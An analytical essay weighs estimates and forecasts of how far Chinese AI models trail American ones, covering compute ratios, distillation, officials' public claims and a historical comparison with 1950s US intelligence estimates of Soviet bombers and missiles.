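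ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute has also changed. In April 2026, its analysts thought that rented compute made up more than a third of China's supply. By November, they had used a new model to cut that estimate to about a fifth, as *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains. However, they think a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models is rented.

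Because the estimate depends on the logarithm of compute, such errors have a limited effect on it. If China had twice as many chips as IFP believes, the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to just under ten. But the measured gap would still be six or seven months, so the difference, which IFP attributes to distillation, would shrink by half.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the November rule on rented chips. If Chinese labs permanently lost a third of their best compute, they would fall about two months further behind at IFP's speed. The six months in ChinaTalk's title refers to a lead in compute, and chips take longer to replace than capability takes to recover. A country whose chip supply grew 2.25-fold a year would need six months to make up the lost third.

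### What following the leader is worth

Distillation has many ordinary uses, but the dispute concerns Chinese companies that distil American models against the owners' terms. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the most detailed report, from Anthropic, described three Chinese firms using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages in five months from five firms, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

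Copying has become more attractive because American companies have changed how they train their models. Hindustan Times reports that they now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, which takes a lot of compute. A follower can train on the finished answers and skip much of the trial and error.

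IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months of the 13-month US lead. Half of the lead corresponds to a factor of four in compute, the square root of the full compute ratio, so distillation helps Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips would. 80,000 Hours also describes the effect this way.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk argued that the true benefit is larger, because distillation is only one way to gain from being behind. It prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying in the leader's slipstream. American labs pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and vendors often sell the same material to more buyers some months later at far lower prices. Followers also know which methods have worked, and they may learn more through published research, gossip or theft.

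ChinaTalk estimates overall that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US at all. Adding two months for unreleased American models, as the article does, raises these gaps to roughly nine and 15 months. Even these estimates may be too low. The 13-month figure assumes that Chinese and American methods are equally good. If Chinese methods are good partly because they came from American labs, a China that could copy nothing would be further behind than its chip shortage implies.

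IFP and ChinaTalk each have a policy aim that the estimates support. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP, lists extending the US lead over China among its goals. ChinaTalk argues that the US has room to slow down, and this argument is stronger the more China depends on American progress. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan, now at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation. His view may not be independent of IFP's, since he was writing for IFP as recently as August.

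The evidence for the size of the effect is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. IFP based its estimate partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. In one such experiment, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test. This shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a much stronger one made by the same company. A large Chinese model already close to the frontier has less to learn from an American one, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with such a model.

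Some people who train models think distillation helps less than IFP believes. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils models itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits are very uneven: they can be massive in an area where a lab has no training process of its own, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. If that is right, the number of messages sent to Claude is weak evidence of how many months they were worth.

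By contrast, the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a constant lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying and releasing better than it fits independent innovation. But the formula above gives a constant lag without any copying whenever the compute ratio and the speed of progress stay the same.

Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a better test. The company says early evidence suggests that they have cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences hold and IFP is right, Chinese models should fall several months further behind over their next few releases, while on Beren's account they should lose much less ground. The November chip rule somewhat complicates the test because it should also widen the gap. Comparing Chinese companies could help separate the two effects. According to AI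 Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he believed that a company that copies can keep closing the gap but will find it hard to overtake. ByteDance's progress before the American defences improved would therefore help show how much distillation matters, although ByteDance has far more money and chips than the start-ups that kept distilling.

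### Could China simply be more efficient?

Besides distillation, more efficient use of chips could also explain the missing 6.5 months. If Chinese developers got four times as much out of each chip as American developers do, they would be as far behind as they are now even without copying anything. AI Under Heaven says that Chinese labs lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and DeepSeek became famous for a model that it said had cost only $6 million to train.

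According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a lab with little compute can gain efficiency by inventing better methods faster than its rivals, replicating their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Only inventing better methods offers a chance of overtaking them, and any of the three narrows the gap only if it helps the follower much more than the leader. When a Chinese lab publishes a method that halves the cost of training, American labs can use it too, and on more chips.

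Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect labs with fewer chips to find improvements faster. DeepSeek's $6 million figure is weak evidence to the contrary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the real cost at probably closer to $1.6 billion, and adds that Western models released around the same time as R1 probably offered more performance for their price. It seems unlikely that Chinese labs could keep a fourfold efficiency advantage for years while American labs could read their papers. A smaller advantage is more plausible, and each doubling of efficiency that American labs could not match would reduce what distillation has to explain by three and a quarter months.

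### Two forecasts for 2028

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, expects China to trail by three to six months through 2028. It starts from estimates that the US had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and it expects those shares to hold through 2027. The group focuses on how much compute a single project can use, which implies a shorter lead than the fivefold national advantage would suggest. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national effort, giving it 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. At IFP's speed, that ratio amounts to a lead of only two to three months.

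So far the AI Futures Project's forecast of the gap has been more accurate than the assumptions behind it. Epoch AI's scores give an average gap of about six months for the first eight months of 2026, at the top of the forecast range. But there is little sign of the single Chinese project that the group assumed. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* described a fiercely competitive commercial industry in April. China's share of new compute has also been lower than assumed, at below 10 percent. Both differences should have left China further behind than the group expected. Distillation, or something else the group gave too little weight, may have made up for them, so the forecast's approximate accuracy is weak evidence for the group's method.

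The AI Futures Project wrote *Why America Wins* to defend its scenario against readers who thought it underrated China. Many of them pointed to China's talent and electricity, and those facts are not in dispute. In the IFP report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues concede that China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the US and has several times as much electricity generating capacity. The Cipher Brief argues that denying China chips will not offset such advantages.

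On electricity, the AI Futures Project replies that a country needs power for AI only after it has the chips, and that the US can probably find enough through 2028. Qian argues more generally that people mistake China's resources for useful capabilities. Part of The Cipher Brief's case is about how quickly companies adopt AI, and China could lead in that even if its best models stayed six months behind.

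The AI Futures Project's reply on talent is less convincing. In its model, a research workforce a thousand times larger, made up of AIs as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold because the researchers run short of compute. The group concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would barely matter. But if speed rises as a fixed power of the workforce's size, these figures imply that four times the talent would almost double the speed. The real effect would be smaller, because the model's AI researchers are better than the average human researcher, but it might still be noticeable. The group's argument about the movement of people and ideas is stronger. American companies hire from all over the world, and Wang notes that many Chinese researchers go to the US for higher pay and more compute.

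These replies apply to the next few years. If rapid AI progress comes only in the 2030s, the AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position, because by then it may be making its own advanced chips in large numbers. The group worries most about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and would prefer the two countries to stop racing. But it recommends much stricter enforcement of chip controls, which it thinks could preserve a strong American lead beyond 2035.

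Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures and gives no probability for either. In the first, the US closes the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Chinese models reach the same capabilities in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

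IFP's figures support the lower end of the 12-to-24-month range. Stopping distillation completely would widen the gap to about 13 months, and ending access to rented chips would add perhaps two more. At IFP's speed, a 24-month gap would require a compute advantage of more than 160 to one. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the US about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That advantage converts to a gap of 11 months at IFP's speed and 12 to 25 months at Astral Codex Ten's.

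Anthropic also expects AI progress to accelerate, which could shorten the lead as measured in months. If both countries made twice as much progress in a year, a 16-fold compute advantage would give a lead of six and a half months instead of 13. Anthropic argues that the acceleration will favour the leader, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and their better models will help to build the next ones. That may be right, but it is an assumption about how AI research will work in 2028, and most of the difference between a 12-month and a 24-month lead depends on it.

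Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and in the same document it asks for tighter chip controls and a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal. A memo from Fudan University, a Chinese institution with its own stake in the argument, fairly observes that the company's February accusations against Chinese labs also stressed the need for export controls. Anthropic does bear some cost for its position, since Hindustan Times reports that its new defences may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. The forecast could be sincere and still profit the company if officials believe it.

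### What would count as a miss

Forecasters usually build a track record by predicting an outcome by a given date. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged China unlikely to take a lasting lead over the US by 2030, the end of Beijing's own timetable. If Chinese models lead year after year before then, that will count against the forecast, whatever the US government did. Anthropic predicts what the lead will be if the US takes certain actions, so its forecast can be checked only if the US takes them.

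| Forecast | Condition | What would be a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first scenario | The US closes the chip loopholes and curbs distillation | China is less than 12 months behind in 2028 |
| Anthropic, second scenario | The loopholes stay open, or the US relaxes its controls | China is a year or more behind in 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Enforcement stays weak and China pools its chips | The gap stays well outside three to six months |
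| Recorded Future | None | China takes a lasting lead by 2030 |

Only one future will happen, so at least one of Anthropic's two scenarios will go untested. A five-month gap in 2028 after lax enforcement would fit the second scenario, but it would not show that strict enforcement could have produced a 12-month lead. The actual policy may also match neither scenario. The US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026 but restricted rented compute in November, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group analyses one scenario of deal-making with China and one of robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

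If the US follows such a path and leads by eight months in 2028, Anthropic could say that officials enforced the rules too weakly, and its critics could say that the rules did not work. Both claims would be consistent with what Anthropic wrote in May 2026.

Anthropic could have prevented this by stating the condition as a quantity. For example, it could have forecast that if American labs have at least 11 times as much compute as Chinese labs at the start of 2028, the gap on Epoch AI's index will average at least 12 months that year. People could check that forecast however well the government enforced its rules, provided they agreed on how many chips China has. A forecast for a ratio of five to one would also be useful, because Washington is choosing between policies and needs to know how much difference the chips make.

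## Statements by officials and executives, and how they have held up

Officials and executives usually give a figure for the US lead in interviews, without saying how they measure it or what conditions it depends on. The table lists their statements alongside benchmark results. The last column gives the gap in months on Epoch AI's index near the date of each statement. Entries marked "avg." give the average gap for the period instead, which is seven months for 2023–2025 and about six for January to August 2026. The daily gap ranged from four to 14 months in 2023–2025, so comparing a statement with the average can reveal only large errors.

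| Date | Speaker | Claimed US lead | Policy favoured | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former Google CEO | 2–3 years | No premature regulation | 14 |
| About Sept 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese start-up 01.AI | 6–9 months | None stated | 7 (avg.) |
| Nov 2024 | Schmidt | US falling behind | Agreements with China on military AI | 7 (avg.) |
| Dec 2024 | Schmidt | About 6 months | None stated | 7 (avg.) |
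| Jan 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI czar | 3–6 months | More data centres | 7 (avg.) |
| Mar 2025 | Lee | 3 months in some core technologies | None stated; called chip controls double-edged | 7 (avg.) |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future, security company | 3–6 months | Guard against distillation, vet chip buyers | 7 (avg.) |
| June 2025 | Sacks | 3–6 months | Less strict AI rules and export controls | 7 (avg.) |
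| Sept 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia CEO | "Nanoseconds" | Let US firms compete in China | 7 (avg.) |
| Nov 2025 | Huang | China "going to win", then "nanoseconds" | Fewer state AI rules | 5–7 |
| Jan 2026 | Donald Trump, US president | "By a lot" | Less regulation, some chip sales to China | 6 (avg.) |
| Jan 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind CEO | 6 months | None stated | 6 (avg.) |
| Apr 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | 3–6 months | Safety rules that do not stifle innovation | 5 |
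| May 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic CEO | 6–12 months in dangerous cyber capabilities | Tighter chip controls | 4–7 (UK AISI, cyber only) |
| June 2026 | Sacks, by then out of office | 6–9 months | No licensing agency for AI | About 6 |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | "A matter of weeks" | Not given in press coverage | 4.4 |
| Late July 2026 | Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | 6–8 months | Cut China off from US chips | About 5 |

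### Which way the errors run

The largest error in the table is an overestimate of the US lead. In May 2024, Schmidt called a lead of two or three years "an eternity", according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. Epoch AI measured the gap at about 14 months at that time, the longest it has recorded. By November, The Harvard Crimson (2024) was reporting Schmidt's view that the US had fallen behind, although no Chinese model has ever led on Epoch AI's index. 5enses' *AI Part 10* (2025) recounts that in December Schmidt thought China might be six months behind. Schmidt's estimate of the lead had thus fallen by at least 18 months between May and December, while the measured gap moved by no more than ten months throughout 2023–2025.

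The estimates from 2025 are lower. Lee's estimate of three months is shorter than any gap Epoch AI found in that period, though Lee was describing selected technologies and thought China was ahead in others. The three estimates of three to six months may have been nearly right, because the seven-month average includes the long gap of spring 2024 and the gap in 2025 was probably shorter.

Most of the 2026 figures hold up well. Hassabis's estimate of six months matches the average, and Bessent's range includes the five-month gap that Epoch AI's scores show for late April. The gap had grown to 7.1 months by mid-July, so it was probably near six in early June, at the bottom of Sacks's range. Amodei's range for cyber, reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), is higher than the UK AI Security Institute's four to seven months. But Amodei was referring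 to the most dangerous capabilities, and the institute found larger gaps on longer tasks.

American speakers overestimated the US lead over China before DeepSeek became famous, and their largest underestimates have come just after strong Chinese releases. They have therefore not consistently made China look closer than it was.

### Reactions to new models

Some speakers said outright that a single model had changed their estimate. Sacks explained the January 2025 figure on television eight days after DeepSeek released R1. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, which was about four months old, and from that estimated a lead of three to six months. Lee had earlier put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind in CryptoPolitan's *China is 6 months behind the US on AI products*. In The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek narrows China-US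 AI gap to three months* (2025), a Reuters interview, he credited DeepSeek and similar firms with narrowing the gap.

Revising an estimate after a release is reasonable, because the measured gap drops on that day too. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the gap on Epoch AI's index fell by 2.7 months. Interconnects cut its estimate from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five, a fall of about three and a half months at the midpoint. Fedasiuk wrote in *China has caught up in frontier AI* that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* That drop is roughly twice the one on Epoch AI's index.

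Fedasiuk's claim does fit the Artificial Analysis index, which put Kimi K3 five to seven weeks behind, but that index favours the tasks Kimi K3 does best. McGuire kept to an estimate of six to eight months in an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026). By Epoch AI's scores, that was too long once Kimi K3 was out.

Sacks's shift from estimating a lag of six to nine months to claiming near parity is harder to justify. It followed the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which did barely better than DeepSeek's April model in CAISI's tests. Sacks could have pointed to Bloomberg Intelligence's LiveBench comparison, in which the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But a three-point drop does not show that a lag of more than six months has shrunk to near parity.

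Bessent's tone also changed that month. In April, Bessent had dismissed a question suggesting that China was catching up rapidly. On 23 June, a week after GLM-5.2 came out, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as quoted in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The measured gap had probably widened between the two statements. However, Bessent may have been referring to how much a Chinese lead would matter rather than how likely it was.

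When the gap grows by a day every day, there is no news event, so less prompts people to raise their estimates again. Qian thinks that many people in Washington "are still living in the DeepSeek shock" almost two years later. Estimates do sometimes go back up. Sacks put the gap at three to six months in June 2025 and at six to nine months a year later, five weeks after CAISI published its estimate of eight months.

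Model releases cannot explain every change of view. Two months before R1, Schmidt decided that the US was behind, citing China's subsidies, electricity and domestically made chips. The sample is also biased, because journalists ask about the gap when a new Chinese model is in the news. The table omits people who held the same view all year but never stated it publicly.

### Different meanings of the gap

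Some of the disagreement arises because the speakers were comparing different things. After Sacks's remarks in June 2025, the White House explained that his estimate of three to six months referred to models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. PC Gamer reported that Huang's "nanoseconds" remark covered both AI technology and chipmaking. By December 2025, however, Huang was calling Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in chips, according to Fortune (2025).

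In May 2024, when Schmidt saw a US lead of years, Lee said that China was still waiting for its "ChatGPT moment", which Americans had experienced 17 months earlier (Rai, 2024, *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*). Lee was talking about public enthusiasm, and a country's chatbots could be only a few months behind technically and still not have caught on.

Reporters sometimes mistake an estimate of how far China lags for a forecast of when it will catch up. In January 2026, Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind" (quoted in Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*). TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) presented this as a forecast that the gap would close within months. That makes Hassabis sound far more worried than he was, since he had doubted whether Chinese companies could go beyond the frontier.

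Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, by contrast, gave a forward-looking estimate that a Chinese company matches the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months, as reported by Tuquero (2026) in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. This range is compatible with Hassabis's six months if Chinese progress is slower than American progress was, although it sounds much more pessimistic about China.

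McGuire attributed a figure of about six months to the joint British and American test of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, but the agencies' preliminary assessment gave no figure in months. The number is plausible, but listeners would have taken it for an official measurement.

### Interests and private knowledge

Huang has an obvious commercial interest in how people judge the US–China AI gap. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) notes that Huang had described China as a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia, while Washington still banned sales of the company's most advanced chips there. In late October 2025, Huang told a Washington audience that the US was "well ahead". About a week later, while complaining about state AI regulation, Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win. Later that day, Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind". Together, these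 statements suggest that Huang was choosing words to suit an argument. Nobody can score them, since none includes a usable number or a date.

On 13 January 2026, Trump said the US was leading China in AI "by a tremendous amount", and the same day his administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China with conditions. PolitiFact rated his claim that the US was leading "by a lot" half true, because experts put the lead at only a few months. A president who thinks the lead is large may worry less about selling chips, but he may also call it large to win credit for his administration.

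Sacks and Schmidt changed their estimates of the US lead but kept much the same recommendations. Sacks opposed heavy AI regulation when he put the lead at three to six months. He did so again in June 2026, when he put it at six to nine months and warned against "an FDA for AI", as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. After Kimi K3, his prescription was still the one he had "championed for years", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In April 2023, Schmidt opposed a six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China", as Fortune (2023) reported. A year later, he believed the US lead was at least two years, and still warned against regulating too early.

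Both may have had other good reasons to oppose regulation, but their estimates of the gap do not seem to have determined their policies. The estimates could still be accurate, and Sacks's June 2026 figure was one of the better ones.

Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI has long attributed much of China's progress to distillation. But Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said that distillation could not explain how good Kimi K3 was, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. He did not estimate the size of the US–China gap.

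Company heads and some officials also know about models that the public cannot use. If they count those models, their estimates of the gap should be about two months longer than estimates based on public releases, by ChinaTalk's reckoning. Bessent's figure of three to six months does not appear to include this difference. In April 2026, days after summoning banks to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, he called the model a "step function change" that would make it very difficult to catch up, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Yet a rival three to six months behind would catch up with the model by October. Bessent may have been repeating a figure he had heard before Mythos.

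Formal estimates are not fully independent of individual opinions. Recorded Future based its estimate of a three-to-six-month gap on Arena-style ratings, other benchmarks and assessments by industry experts. If those experts had formed their views from the news about R1, the report repeated the same reaction in a more authoritative form.

### Chinese executives

Chinese executives have at times described a longer gap than American commentators have. Until DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, many of China's technology leaders said they were far behind, according to The Kathmandu Post. During that same period, Schmidt was telling Harvard that China had taken the lead. In an interview published in English in November 2024 and excerpted by the investment firm BOND, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that for 30 years Chinese companies "basically didn't participate in real technological innovation."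 He wanted China to start contributing instead of following others.

Executives at the large companies sounded cautious again in late 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, Hindustan Times reported. Neither estimated the US–China gap in months. Executives of companies with other sources of income can warn investors about delays at less risk. Start-ups such as Zhipu and Moonshot have to keep releasing models to raise money, which gives them a reason to sound close to the frontier.

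### Forecasts with a date

The clearest forecast by an individual can be tested within months. In June 2026, after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Elon Musk predicted that China would have an equivalent model "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". Tom's Hardware (2026) reported the exchange.

Musk's forecast amounts to a lag of about seven to ten months from Fable 5's public launch, and the low end of that range matches Epoch AI's long-run average. It was a sensible guess, though Musk had earlier misjudged Anthropic. In September 2025, he said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", and less than a year later he admitted to having been "clearly wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*.

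Tang's reply will probably prove wrong if it meant before the end of 2026. The Epoch estimate that Ahmed cited in late November put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind American models, level with those from before Fable 5's launch. Zhipu's next flagship is late, so another Chinese company would have to produce the model in the remaining weeks of December. Musk's prediction runs until the end of March. On scaling01's trend line, China's best models would match Mythos Preview, Fable 5's restricted predecessor, about three weeks before then.

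Neither man defined "equivalent". Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on about a third of Moonshot's published benchmarks and on one Arena coding test, so Tang could say that the forecast came true in July. But Kimi K3 was still five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index in September. A fair rule would be to count the first Chinese model that scores within one point of Fable 5 on that index, since Epoch AI treats such scores as equal.

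A narrow miss would also be hard to interpret. Musk and Tang spoke five months before the US restricted rented chips, and American companies have since improved their defences against distillation. If no Chinese model matches Fable 5 by April, Musk and Tang may have misjudged Chinese developers, or American policy may have delayed a model that would otherwise have arrived on time.

Older forecasts have had mixed results. In November 2017, Schmidt expected the US to stay ahead for five years and China then to catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The US did stay ahead for those five years, but nine years after the forecast China has not caught up, although it is closer than it was in 2024. In March 2025, the think tank CSIS said it was unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, according to Lim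 (2025) in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.* The lead has stayed shorter than that.

Lee predicted around September 2024 that AI apps would be spreading much faster in China than in the US by early 2025. Figures from 80,000 Hours are evidence against this, at least for chatbots. In late 2026, ByteDance's chatbot had about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had more than twice as many weekly users. But these figures cover only one product from each country, and ChatGPT's total includes users worldwide.

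A week before Kimi K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* contrasted this claim with the new model's success. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier but did not refute the claim, since Fable 5 remained ahead. Because the claim has no date and does not define "truly", little short of a clear Chinese lead could refute it.

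Asked in late July 2026 whether the US would maintain or expand its advantage over the following year, McGuire answered "Expand". Whether this forecast proves correct may depend on which estimate of the starting gap is used. If China is six months behind in July 2027, the US lead will have grown from the roughly five months on Epoch AI's index when McGuire spoke, but not from McGuire's own figure of six to eight months. The result could also depend on whether a Chinese company happens to release a strong model that month. Comparing Epoch AI's average gap for the year before the forecast with its average for the year after would avoid both problems.

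## Declassified US estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles

It is too early to judge many forecasts about Chinese AI, but historians can check 1950s US intelligence forecasts of Soviet weapons, because the government has declassified many of them and later evidence established what the Soviets built. Most of the forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint judgements of the CIA, the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote.

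In January 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, about four times as many as it actually had. That December, they wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1962. It had four ICBM launchers at the start of that period and 38 at the end.

### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union had two types of heavy bomber meant to reach North America, the jet-powered Bison and the propeller-driven Bear. American worry about them grew after an air display in Moscow in 1955. According to the CIA's historical essay *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten Bisons seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts assumed that up to 40 might exist, because an air force can rarely fly all its aircraft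 on one day. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), however, ten bombers of both types passed the stand six times.

The trick, if it was one, explains only a small part of the error. In January 1956, the agencies thought the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in service, which was not wildly wrong. Observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together that April. The large error was in the forecast of how fast the fleet would grow. In March 1956, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* predicted 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. A 1954 estimate, made before the display, had predicted only about 100 jet heavy bombers by that date. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, so the later forecast was less accurate even though the agencies had more information.

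Another common explanation for the forecast of 700 bombers relies on photographs taken four months after it. In this account, an American U-2 spy plane photographed about 30 Bisons at one airfield in July 1956, and analysts supposedly multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases. By a different account, the July photographs covered nine bomber bases and showed no Bisons at any of them.

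Analysts also studied the Moscow factory that made the Bison. The CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) is devoted to the size of its buildings. Floor space helps to show how many aircraft a factory could make, but actual output depends on government orders. The report cannot have caused the forecast of 800 bombers, because it came out nine months later.

The table compares forecasts of the heavy bomber fleet with later findings. The 1957 and 1958 estimates include tankers, which refuel bombers in flight.

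| Year | Forecasts of March 1956 to January 1957 | 1957 estimate | 1958 estimate | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 220 | 90–150 | – | 65–85 (May) |
| 1959 | 700 | 250–450 | 100–150 | At most about 200 |
| 1960 | 800 | 400–600 | 100–200 | At most about 200 |
| 1962 | – | 400–600 | 200–300 | At most about 200 |

The finding for 1957 comes from an internal CIA memo, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). It notes that the Soviet programme had "again lagged behind our estimates" and casts doubt on the figure of 800. However, it recommends waiting for several more months of evidence before publishing a correction on such a contentious subject.

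John Eisenhower, the president's son, described the agencies' disagreement over the 1957 estimate in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the numbers too high, and the Navy preferred the low end. The Air Force said the range should count bombers but not tankers, which implied a larger fleet. A year later, the agencies concluded that the Soviets had probably decided against a rapid buildup of these aircraft and cut the forecast for 1960 by more than half.

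### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test. On 4 October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The CIA thought the satellite and the missile probably used the same main rocket stages, so Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviets could build a rocket able to reach the US, but it didn't show how many they would build.

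In November, the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Dwight Eisenhower that American bombers would soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. It regarded 1960 to 1962 as the critical period. According to *Memorandum From Briber to Killian*, the chemist George Kistiakowsky thought that the 1958 missile estimate agreed fairly well with the committee's timing but still sounded too conservative. The agreement between the estimate and the committee is little evidence that either was right, since nobody had yet found a missile base.

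The figure of 500 missiles comes from the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate that the agencies approved that December. They expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The Army disagreed about the missile's range and the Joint Staff about the timing, but nobody disputed the figure of 500.

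Later estimates counted launchers instead of missiles, which makes the change in the forecasts look larger than it was. The agencies had imagined 500 missiles at 50 sites with five launchers each, or 250 launchers with two missiles apiece. The forecast of 250 launchers was still more than six times the 38 that existed in mid-1962.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares several of the later forecasts with the actual number of launchers. The table combines its figures with those in two declassified documents from 1961, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Where the agencies disagreed, the table gives the main estimate or, for August 1960, the one the CIA's director preferred.

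| Middle of year | Estimate of February 1960 | August 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | – | – | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 (September) | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | – | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 400 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

### What the Soviets could build and what they planned

The agencies picked the number 500 arbitrarily, as they said in the 1957 estimate. They wanted to know whether the Soviet economy could bear a large missile programme, so they costed a hypothetical one. They concluded that the economy could bear it, with output peaking at about 40 missiles a month and launch systems costing between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion. They also wrote that they had no evidence that the Soviets were planning such a programme.

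However, the summary at the front left out that last point. It said that the Soviets would seek a "substantial" capability as rapidly as possible, and a footnote arbitrarily defined this as 500 missiles. A reader could easily mistake that number for a Soviet goal. Later estimates repeated it. By John Eisenhower's account, the 1958 estimate still said the Soviets could field 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly in 1961.

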